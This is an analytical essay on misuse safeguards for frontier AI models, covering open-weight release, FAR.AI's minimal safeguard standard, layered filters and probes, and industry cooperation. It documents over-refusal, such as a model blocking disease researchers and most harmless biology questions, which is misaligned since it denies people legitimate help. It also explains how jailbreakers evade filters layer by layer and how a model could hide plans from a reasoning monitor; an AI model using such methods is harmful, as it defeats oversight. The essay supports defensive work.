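A minimum standard for closed models will hardly stop organised criminals from carrying out attacks like these, because they can already use open models. The same is probably true of simple explosives and other tasks that don't require a frontier model. Safeguards on popular chatbots would still stop some impulsive people, who are unlikely to set up another model themselves. On harder tasks, such as building the most serious kind of software attack, open models still lagged behind closed ones in July. Kimi K3 built such an attack for none of 41 test problems, while the best closed models did so for about 20.

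By October the difference may have been much smaller. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, while K3.1 Pro, released three months later, solved 81%.

A minimum standard for closed models therefore wouldn't make frontier AI safe on its own. There is still a case for one, because it would delay misuse of the newest and most dangerous abilities by several months at a time, but open-weight models would need a separate solution.

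### The case for open release

Stopping open releases altogether would sacrifice several benefits of open-weight models that AISI lists. Organisations can run them privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks and pay only for the computing power. They can also rely on a model that nobody else can change or withdraw. A hospital that can't share patient records with an outside company has good reason to want a model it can run privately.

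Open-weight models also help safety research, some of which requires access to the weights. AISI uses such models in its work, and FAR.AI needed them to prepare the requests for its leaderboard.

Supporters of open release argue that it helps defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Cisco has also released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

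Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't. He seems right about organisations with few technical staff, which are slow to adopt any new tool. Delangue's argument works better for large technology companies, which can adopt a new model almost as quickly as an attacker.

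Most of the benefits AISI lists don't require a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. A company that wants a cheap, private assistant for its accounts or code doesn't need that ability. A developer may therefore be able to remove much of the biological danger from a model and keep most of its value. This is harder in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

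### What developers can do before release

A safeguard for a downloaded model has to work even when the user has full control of the model. The simplest approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a misuser who gets past the model's refusals doesn't find that knowledge behind them.

FAR.AI's Adam Gleave favours this approach, according to the introduction to his interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Its main weakness is that users can give the model the documents the developer left out of its training data, either as text to read or through further training. This takes more effort and expertise than a jailbreak because the misuser has to find the right material first. That may stop many amateurs, but it is less likely to stop a state or a well-funded group.

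Filtering training data also works better for specialised facts than for general skills. A developer can remove papers about a particular group of viruses and keep most of the other biology. But a model that understands code well can work out how to attack it without much training data about hacking.

Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro is an example of this difficulty. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the open model wouldn't exceed the hacking abilities already freely available. On Moonshot's test of attacking real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81% for the released version. Removing the material doubled the failure rate but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

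The cuts had only a small effect, perhaps partly because they came late in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal of further training. Removing material from that later stage couldn't erase what K3 had already learned. Filtering the original training data might have done more, but Moonshot would have had to retrain one of the world's largest open models from scratch.

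Another approach is to let the model learn dangerous material but confine that knowledge to parts the developer can remove. Gleave is also optimistic about GRAM, a recent technique from AE Studio and Anthropic that does this. In principle, a developer could offer the complete model to approved researchers through its own service and publish the weights without the dangerous parts. With filtering alone, it would have to train two models.

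As with filtering, the developer has to decide which material is dangerous, and a user can still teach the published version what it lacks. With this approach, some of the knowledge may also end up outside the parts meant to hold it, so developers would need to test whether the published version can quickly recover the missing ability with a little extra training. Gleave's optimism about both methods is informed, but the evidence from Moonshot suggests that neither will be easy to apply to hacking.

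Developers could also wait longer before publishing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July, 11 days later. The gap for K3.1 Pro was similar, at 12 days. The British and American institutes published their cyber assessment of K3 on 23 July, which left four days to act on it. If Moonshot had waited three months, outside testers could have examined the model properly while Moonshot could still withhold the weights, and defenders would have had more time to prepare. Legitimate users would temporarily lose some of the benefits of open release.

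All three measures have the same problem that FAR.AI found among closed models, because someone who wants to misuse a model can download whichever open-weight model has the fewest restrictions. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks in a software-attack test, more than K3.1 Pro did after the cuts, so anyone who wanted the ability K3.1 Pro had lost could get it from DeepSeek's model.

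## The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI's remedy for unequal protection is its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, which describes how well a model's safeguards should work at minimum. The standard applies to every frontier model, although open-weight models would have difficulty meeting it once users had altered them.

### What Version 1.0 requires

The standard defines the attacks a model should withstand and lets the developer choose the defences. The attacks come from the 67 building blocks that FAR.AI used for its leaderboard. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request and can work alone, 21 strengthen an attack, 17 change the form of the text, and six are follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues write that "no known or readily discoverable instance" of these attacks, alone or combined, should reliably get operational help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological,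 nuclear or explosive weapons.

Operational help means specific guidance that someone could act on, such as a method, a quantity or a sequence of steps, rather than a general outline. "Readily discoverable" covers attacks that a cheap automated search would find, so blocking only the exact prompts people share online isn't enough.

The standard does not define "reliably" with a number. An attack that works on 70% of requests would fall below the leaderboard's 75% threshold but still give a misuser most of the answers. The standard also does not specify how long a developer must search before stopping. Anyone writing the standard into a contract would have to settle both points first.

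### A minimum instead of a definition of "secure enough"

How much protection is enough depends on who might attack, what they already know and how much harm the model's help would add. Timm and colleagues think a full answer requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. FAR.AI asks the easier question of whether a developer could stop this attack with defences that other frontier developers already use.

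Passing the minimal standard is only weak evidence of security, because it covers one kind of attack in a few domains. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, withstood FAR.AI's attacks but not a universal jailbreak that became known within a week.

Failing the standard is much stronger evidence than passing it, because one reliable jailbreak is enough to prove that someone trying to misuse the model can get past its safeguards. If rival models withstand the same attack, the developer can't argue that nobody knows how to stop it. But a failure doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since its answers may be wrong or no more useful than a textbook.

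The drawback of this approach is that the minimum can't exceed current practice. If every developer neglected a dangerous attack, the standard couldn't require a defence against it. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences improve, so the best-protected developers will in effect set the requirements for the rest.

### The five recommended defences

Timm and colleagues recommend five measures for meeting the minimum standard. Three are monitors or filters, which work only while the developer, or a host it trusts, runs the model. The other two, on training and testing, also apply to open-weight models.

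A reasoning monitor reads what a model writes for itself before answering, including any plans for using tools, so it can stop a harmful answer before the user sees any of it. A user can ask for an answer in an unusual form that a filter won't recognise, but the model's reasoning doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style. The monitor fails if the model gives harmful help without first writing down what it is doing. Training the model to avoid triggering the monitor might also teach it to hide its plans.

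**Monitoring the model's internal activity.** As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to score how harmful the exchange looks, and it can update the score continuously as the model writes. Disguising the text works less well against a probe because the model can only help if its activations represent what the user wants.

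Probes also need very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, estimates that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 20,000 times less computation than a small separate model reading the same text. But probes need careful calibration, and Anthropic's probes flagged harmless scientific questions more often than its separate filters did. A probe also depends on the activations of one model, so a developer has to train a new probe for each release.

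**Filtering requests and answers.** An input filter checks the request before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's original system, in which the input filter also looked for attempts to get past the output filter.

This design's weakness is that neither filter checks the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could hide a harmful request among harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer. Anthropic now uses a filter that checks the answer together with the request. Timm and colleagues add that filters should take the earlier conversation into account, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages.

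**Ranking instructions.** Developers can train a model to put their instructions above the user's, so that a user can't switch off its safety rules or give it a new role that permits anything. Some also train the model to reason about conflicting instructions before it answers. This defence is part of the model and doesn't check inputs or outputs separately, so if a user persuades the model to answer anyway, only the other layers can stop the answer. It also works less well if the model trusts instructions from any business that builds on it, because someone who intends misuse can sign up as a business.

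**Testing against combined attacks.** Attacks often work better together than alone, so a developer that tests them one at a time will overestimate its protection. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each jailbreak testers find into a template for future tests. Testing does not block attacks by itself, and it covers only the kinds of attack testers have thought of.

### Why layers help, and when they don't

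Suppose each layer of defence misses one attack in ten. If the layers fail independently, one attack in 100 gets past two of them. The table compares this case with one in which half of each layer's misses come from a weakness that all the layers share.

| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if failures are independent | Attacks that get through if half the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
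| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

If the layers share a weakness, the second removes about half of the successful attacks and the third removes almost none. Two filters are likely to share a weakness if they were trained on the same data or built from similar models.

Anthropic's experiments support this. Cunningham and colleagues compared pairs of defences on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. The errors of a probe and a separate filter were more independent than those of two separate filters, and combining the probe and filter stopped considerably more attacks. Adding a second filter of the same type helped only a little.

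How a developer connects the layers also matters. In Anthropic's newest system, a probe checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a filter that takes more compute to run. This saves a lot of compute, but an attack that the probe misses never reaches the filter. The probe therefore has to be sensitive enough to flag even mildly suspicious exchanges, which is acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

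The table also assumes that the attacker can't learn from failure. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked them can work on one layer at a time. If each layer takes ten hours to beat, three take about 30, so the difficulty adds up instead of multiplying. At present, attackers can often tell. In its biology tests, SecureBio can distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by the system around it, and an attacker with the same access could too.

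### What the defences cost

According to the launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, existing methods can fix every weakness that FAR.AI found. The best evidence on the drawbacks of such methods comes from Anthropic, whose 2025 filters added 23% to the computation needed to run a model and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues concede that these drawbacks made the system hard to deploy.

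For a fairer comparison, they rebuilt the older system and measured three newer designs against it. They counted a weakness as high-risk if a single attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

| System | Extra computation (older system = 100) | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
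| One filter reading request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, expensive filter if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, expensive filter if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the rebuilt system cost as much to run as the original, the newest system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the most expensive design. The saving over the older system is about 29-fold, which is still large. The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears, because the rebuilt system refused 0.073% of traffic, not 0.38%.

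The newest system also resisted human attackers well. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it, about one person's working year, and found one high-risk weakness and no universal jailbreak. Attackers had found four universal jailbreaks in the older system, which took 27 hours each on average. But the evidence that the newest system is stronger is based on small numbers. At the older system's rate, the same number of attempts would have revealed about four high-risk weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

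These tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cyberattacks. Filters may block more legitimate requests in cybersecurity, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. For the weapons tested, the evidence supports FAR.AI's argument, since a company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford these defences.

### How long it takes to catch up

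Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic introduced its filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added layered defences to ChatGPT Agent that July. OpenAI's system first uses a fast filter to check whether a conversation concerns biology, and runs a second filter that needs more compute only if it does. Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of both companies' current safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

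A developer starting now could move faster, because Anthropic has published much of what it learned. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI already block many biology requests before their models answer, so they don't have to start from scratch in other domains.

Google DeepMind seems to have strengthened that barrier without releasing a new model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous biology questions rose from 46% to 74%. All the earlier refusals came from the model itself, but almost all the later ones came from a filter around it.

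The evidence that Grok improved quickly is less clear. Grok 4.7 scored 93.3 on F5's security index, while Grok 4.5 scored 45.2 in August, the lowest score on F5 Labs' leaderboard. But F5's score for Grok 4.3 rose from 16.25 in July to 70.28 in August, so a single model's score can change by more than 50 points in a month.

A model that meets the minimum at launch may also fall below it later if its protection weakens. SecureBio found that Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of hazardous biology questions in early October and about 80% a month later. The rate fell because the system around the model was blocking fewer of the questions.

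Closed models also lead open-weight ones by less than a year, so a developer has to build safeguards for a series of models instead of starting over after each release.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. That average includes everyone who uses Claude for email or code, so biologists may be refused much more often. When SecureBio asked Claude Opus 5.5 harmless and borderline biology questions on 29 October, the model answered only 37.3% of them, while Grok 4.7 answered between 97% and 99%.

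Constantin reports that the people affected included researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whom Claude blocked during a hantavirus outbreak. Such a refusal could slow the response to disease, one of the harms that biological safeguards are supposed to prevent.

The Minimal Standard, like the leaderboard, sets no limit on how often a model can refuse legitimate requests. A developer whose model fails might reply that it chose to answer more questions, and that its rivals look safer partly because their models refuse scientists' questions. This complicates FAR.AI's claim that better engineering would prevent the failures it found.

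There is good evidence that developers can reduce wrong refusals without giving up much safety. A week after SecureBio's first test, Opus 5.5 answered 56.7% of the harmless and borderline questions while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper that introduced SecureBio's test, compared 52 models and concluded that models can refuse more high-risk questions without refusing more biology in general. Better engineering has reduced the trade-off but hasn't removed it, since Opus 5.5 still left more than four in ten of the harmless and borderline questions unanswered.

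A later version of the standard could set a maximum for wrong refusals alongside the minimum for blocked attacks. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how often their safeguards block harmless requests, and that they give vetted researchers access to a less restricted version with extra oversight. Developers would need to report on each version separately, because the same model can have strong safeguards for the public and weaker ones for a laboratory.

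### Other objections to the standard

Developers may train their models to withstand FAR.AI's attacks without making them much harder to break in other ways. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public attacks they collected because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording, so they clearly think narrow fixes are common. No developer could train a model on all 100 million combinations, but a model could learn to recognise the 67 building blocks. A good retest would therefore need new building blocks as well as new combinations.

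FAR.AI held some attacks back, which makes its test harder to train for. Gray Swan goes further by keeping all its benchmark questions private and drawing new attacks from its contests. Even a model trained to pass FAR.AI's test would be safer against the attacks that are easiest to find, which is the main purpose of a minimum standard.

The omission of adaptive attacks is more serious, although FAR.AI plans to add them later. Anthropic's experience suggests how much they matter. Ordinary participants in its paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the design that puts a filter needing little compute before one needing more, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Version 1.0 reasonably tests whether a model can resist someone who copies attacks from the internet, but not whether it would resist a skilled team.

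The standard also doesn't measure uplift, so it ignores the jailbreak tax, the capability a model loses when it is jailbroken, which can be large. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions, it got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The loss seems to be much smaller in newer models. Timm and colleagues plan to measure capability in future versions.

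FAR.AI also writes the standard, runs the test and grades the results. Cunningham and colleagues thank it for attacking versions of Anthropic's safeguards, so Anthropic, like OpenAI, had FAR.AI's help finding weaknesses before the two companies ranked highest. Such help is useful and doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders can't fully check the test without the unredacted report.

### Who should run the tests

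Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information. FAR.AI's leaderboard wouldn't count as an audit under this proposal, because FAR.AI tested the models through the same channel as any paying customer. An auditor could also look at how the safeguards work, interview staff and check whether the company follows its own policies.

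The proposal describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them. The next level requires more access and covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

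Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. FAR.AI limits its industry revenue for a similar purpose, but it set that limit itself and could change it.

The proposal recommends that a nonprofit oversee the auditors. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. This would address the objection that FAR.AI sets the standard it tests against, because FAR.AI could still propose attacks and run tests, but another body would decide what counts as a pass. Some of the paper's authors work at organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they too could benefit from greater demand for audits.

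Governments can also test models themselves. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest that the US centre organised with Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives a step-by-step plan that a developer or regulator could use without adopting FAR.AI's list of attacks.

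The US Government Accountability Office has no business with AI developers to protect, and its covert tests gave them no chance to prepare. But according to Bot Mutiny, it didn't release the results of its spring tests to the public until 18 November. FAR.AI published within about two weeks of its last round of testing.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the system changes, with automated checks between full audits. The Minimal Standard would work well as one of those checks. FAR.AI's random search cost only a few thousand dollars for each of the two models it broke, so a tester could repeat it after every release. An outside tester also doesn't need the developer's permission, whereas a developer that grants confidential access can often influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results.

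## What developers gain from protecting their models, alone and together

Known defences would stop the attacks in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, and any company that can train a frontier model can afford them. But FAR.AI's argument also gives a developer a reason not to pay for them. If the public is only as safe as the least-protected model, a developer's spending on defences doesn't make the public safer while a rival leaves a capable model open to misuse.

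### Two developers deciding whether to pay

Suppose two developers each have a model capable enough to help with an attack. Safeguards lower each developer's payoff by 2, and they prevent harm only if both developers have them, because attackers will use whichever model is unprotected. If both protect their models, each gains 5 by avoiding the lawsuits, bad press and political crackdown that would follow an attack. The table shows one developer's net payoff.

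| | Rival protects | Rival doesn't protect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer protects | 5 − 2 = 3 | −2 |
| Developer doesn't protect | 0 | 0 |

Each developer does best by copying the other, so neither wants to be the only one to start protecting its model or the only one to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A developer will adopt safeguards if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will too, since 40% of 5 is 2. The two companies only need credible evidence about each other's safeguards, such as an independent test that both trust, and nobody has to force them.

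Now suppose each developer gains only 1 from prevention, because the public bears most of the harm. A developer that protects its model alongside its rival gets 1 − 2 = −1, so it would do better to stop, and neither protects. Assurance that the other will protect doesn't help, and the companies wouldn't even want a binding agreement, because both are better off when neither protects. If prevention is worth 20 to everyone else, society is still 18 better off overall when both protect, which is a good case for outside pressure. A fine of more than 2 for leaving a model unprotected would make both developers protect, whatever each expected of the other.

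The first case probably better describes a large attack that investigators trace to a chatbot, since the reaction could hurt the whole industry. The second better describes ransomware, which costs its victims a great deal but costs the AI developer very little.

Both cases assume the weakest-link rule, which is too strong when misusers have to search for a model that will comply. Suppose instead that one developer's safeguards alone prevent half the harm, and that full prevention is again worth 5 to each developer. Each then gains 2.5 by protecting its model, at a cost of 2, whether or not the other does the same, so both protect without needing assurance about the other. If one developer's safeguards prevented 80% of the harm, the second developer would gain only 1 by adding its own, less than the cost, and would leave the work to the first. So a developer that believes FAR.AI's subtitle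 has less reason to spend money on safeguards than one that believes the more careful text below it.

### What safety policies allow when a rival is careless

Most leading developers have published a policy stating which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every member firm has such a policy and that all of them cover advanced cyber threats. Some also contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if rivals offer similar capability with less protection. Companies revise these policies often, so clauses from 2025 may have changed.

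OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has the most explicit clause, which allows the company to lower its own requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI must judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay better protected than the rival. It has since added other checks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

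Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It recommends some measures for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them, and warns that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on what others do. This is close to the first two-developer case, except that the framework doesn't specify what evidence about rivals would be enough.

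Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a clause like OpenAI's, under which Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace.

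Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserves its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that only matches one already on the market may not qualify. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy hosted by the research group METR, applies the idea more narrowly. It drops certain protections against theft for models less capable than an available open-weight model, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little.

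In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, SpaceXAI (still called xAI in many documents) set a fixed limit: its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of the requests they are meant to refuse. A fixed limit does not loosen when rivals are careless, but whether a model meets it depends heavily on whether the requests come with a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of FAR.AI's 360 plain requests, or 4.2%, which would just meet such a limit. With any of the universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found, it would far exceed the limit.

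Developers reasonably say that safeguards have drawbacks. If a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, refusing a legitimate biologist does harm and may prevent none. Critics worry that companies will keep weakening their safeguards, each citing another's weak ones as justification. OpenAI's condition limits this, because a company that must stay better protected than its worst rival can't lower the minimum. But it can still bring its safeguards much closer to that minimum, as can any other company with a similar condition. If the least-protected developer's policy has no such condition, it could then cite its rivals' relaxed safeguards and weaken its own further.

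Much also depends on how a company estimates the added risk. A developer that assumes every misuser already knows which models are weak will badly underestimate what its own safeguards achieve. In the earlier example with four models, misusers who start with the weak models succeed 77% of the time. If the developer of one of the two strong models lowers its safeguards to the level of the weak ones, that rises only to 82%. For misusers who start with the strong models, however, the chance of success rises from 40% to 58% if they try the newly weakened model second, and to 75% if they try it first.

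If developers use whatever is already available as the baseline for judging a new model, every badly protected release makes the next one look less dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question that may benefit from a common approach across the industry. A fixed threshold of the kind Gleave favours would avoid this problem, though it would also require some safeguards that achieve little.

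### Reasons to protect a model whatever rivals do

A developer may benefit from its safeguards whatever other developers do. When prevention is worth only 1 to each company, a private benefit of more than 1 turns the situation into an assurance game, and a benefit of more than 2 makes safeguards worthwhile even if the rival has none.

One such benefit is lower legal liability. Timm and colleagues cite news coverage of a Florida lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of letting ChatGPT help mass shooters. Someone harmed in an attack will sue the company whose model the attacker used, and strong safeguards make such a lawsuit less likely and easier to defend. But a developer might argue in court that the attacker could have gotten the same help from another model. If judges accept that argument, weak safeguards at one company reduce the legal risk for all the others.

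Customers are a second reason to protect models, and they can now compare models more easily. Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index partly to help users and decision-makers choose between models, and Gray Swan publishes a report on each model it tests. A bank or a school doesn't want a chatbot that explains how to make explosives, but it does want one that answers ordinary questions. Customers who pay for coding help may care much more about getting their questions answered than about jailbreaks.

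These commercial incentives are probably strongest for biological safeguards, where refusing broadly loses developers few sales, and weakest for cyber safeguards. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a biology question and switched him to a less capable model. He expects developers to refuse broadly wherever little money is at stake. They can't do that in cybersecurity, because writing malware looks a lot like ordinary programming and developers earn much of their revenue from coding agents.

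The gain in reputation is the hardest to judge. FAR.AI hopes its leaderboard will "turn security into a race worth winning", but neither Google nor SpaceXAI appears to have responded to it publicly. SpaceXAI also had other bad publicity that month. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety in general, gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral. Later tests suggest that Gemini's and Grok's safeguards have improved in some areas, but nothing shows that embarrassment caused the improvement.

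### Why a strong developer might help a weak one

Suppose prevention is worth 5 to one developer and 1 to its rival, and safeguards cost each of them 2. If only the first has safeguards, it has spent 2 without preventing anything. It could spend another 1 on giving its rival data and advice. If this cuts the rival's cost from 2 to 0.5, the rival gains 0.5 by protecting its model. If it does, the first developer ends up with 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 instead of −2. A careful developer gains more from helping its rival when the weakest-link rule is more accurate.

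Gleave thinks sharing the data used to train refusals should have little downside, at least between companies in the same country. Strong developers could share examples of requests a model should refuse, along with harmless ones that look similar, or a recipe for generating both. The borderline cases help a developer avoid refusing too much. He would publish a good part of such a collection for cyberattacks, but he would share one for biology only in private, since a misuser could learn what to ask from a list of questions that no model should answer.

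Other defences are harder to pass on, because a probe works for only one model and training code is tied to a company's own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their general methods, but these help only companies that are willing to do the engineering. A company that sells its models partly on safety may also prefer to keep its lead.

Distrust hinders even small exchanges of information between developers. At a FAR.AI workshop, someone proposed that developers tell each other before training a model that reasons in a form people can't read, without revealing how they would do it. According to Gleave, companies still resisted because they feared leaking trade secrets, and he concluded that a third party would probably have to organise this kind of cooperation.

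### The Frontier Model Forum

The obvious third party is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members all signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about frontier risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, describes what the agreement covers: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as people trying to manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their filters or generate training data that closes a known gap.

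The agreement has produced some of what Gleave wants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test questions for requests that could serve good or bad purposes. It says the sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures. An outside review, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025), had said that the details of how companies use the agreement were unclear.

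Membership is the main limit. In testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's executive director listed six members:

| Developer | Forum member in June 2026? | July leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No universal jailbreak found |
| OpenAI | Yes | No universal jailbreak found |
| Google | Yes | 18 found by random search |
| SpaceXAI | No | 63 found by random search |
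| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Yes | Not tested |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai | No | Not tested |

The three companies with failing grades from the Future of Life Institute are all outside the Forum. But Google's result shows that membership isn't enough to protect a model. Google had access to the jailbreaks that members shared, though the public record doesn't show whether these included any similar to those that worked on Gemini.

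The Forum planned in February to try sharing information with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this. According to a copy of the Forum's membership conditions on Longterm Wiki, a company that wants to join must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, be able to delay a release over safety, and commit money and staff time for at least three years. These conditions are sensible for a group of careful companies, but they may exclude the developers whose safeguards most need to improve. Sharing jailbreaks and defences with non-members would do more to raise the minimum level of protection than deeper cooperation among the six members.

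Anyone can already read the Frontier Model Forum's public guidance. Its *Publications* include a July 2026 brief on testing whether models give dangerous help in several languages, a weakness that groups such as Boko Haram could exploit.

### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November the Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which Ferreira compares to CVSS, the scoring system that software companies use to rank security flaws. Anthropic had published a draft scale months earlier, when Claude Fable 5 returned to the market after a brief suspension connected with export controls. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies working on that draft with Anthropic.

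A shared severity scale would address a problem that FAR.AI repeatedly encounters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables for fixing it, and don't promise to act. With an agreed score, a company would find it harder to dismiss a jailbreak that its competitors treat as an emergency. The score could also help customers and insurers. But it wouldn't oblige anyone to fix anything, and a company with no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks may never hear about the finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete channel.

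### Warnings about banned users

Companies could also warn each other about the people they ban. In the earlier example, the success rate of misusers who start at a strong model fell by roughly half when failing there became more likely to end their attempt. Shared warnings might have a similar effect, but only if the weak developers receive and act on them. A warning from Anthropic to OpenAI doesn't help if the misuser goes to Grok.

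The Forum's agreement covers information about "potential threat actors", so members can apparently exchange some warnings of this kind. The Forum's public reports don't mention shared lists of banned users.

Misusers can also get round a ban by buying another account. Gleave said everyone he knows in China has a Claude account, although Anthropic doesn't allow them there. He suggests requiring users of the newest models to pay a deposit of perhaps $500, which they would lose if the company banned them before they had spent it. This would make repeated bans expensive without requiring anyone to prove their identity, since the deposit is more than eight times the $58 that FAR.AI spent per universal jailbreak on Grok. It would also shut out many students and people in poorer countries. Services that resell access to many models could help by giving each customer a consistent pseudonym, so that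 a developer could recognise someone it had already banned.

Privacy is a serious objection to sharing bans, because most people on a shared list could be innocent. Suppose a company has a million users, of whom 100 are dangerous. Its monitors catch 90 of them and wrongly flag one in 1,000 of the rest, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 8% of the people on the list are dangerous. If every company banned everyone on it, about 1,000 innocent people, such as toxicologists, novelists and curious teenagers, would lose access to all the leading models because of one company's mistakes.

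Technology companies have found a partial solution in child protection. Through Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, they share signals such as usernames linked to abuse. Each company treats a signal as a reason to investigate, then decides for itself whether the account has broken its rules. AI companies could do the same for the small number of cases that involve weapons, and share as little of the conversation as possible. European data protection law would still require a legal basis for sharing personal information, and users would need a way to challenge mistakes.

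### What competition law allows

Competition law makes companies cautious about any agreement with rivals, but an agreement to share technical information about attacks is probably the safest kind. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Jailbreaks are similar enough to software flaws that the same reasoning should apply, especially if companies don't discuss prices or product plans.

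An agreement to refuse the same customers is riskier because it could look like a boycott. An agreement to delay products or limit their capabilities might look like competitors restricting supply. A good safety reason may be a defence, but a company's lawyers will want to know whether it is before the company signs.

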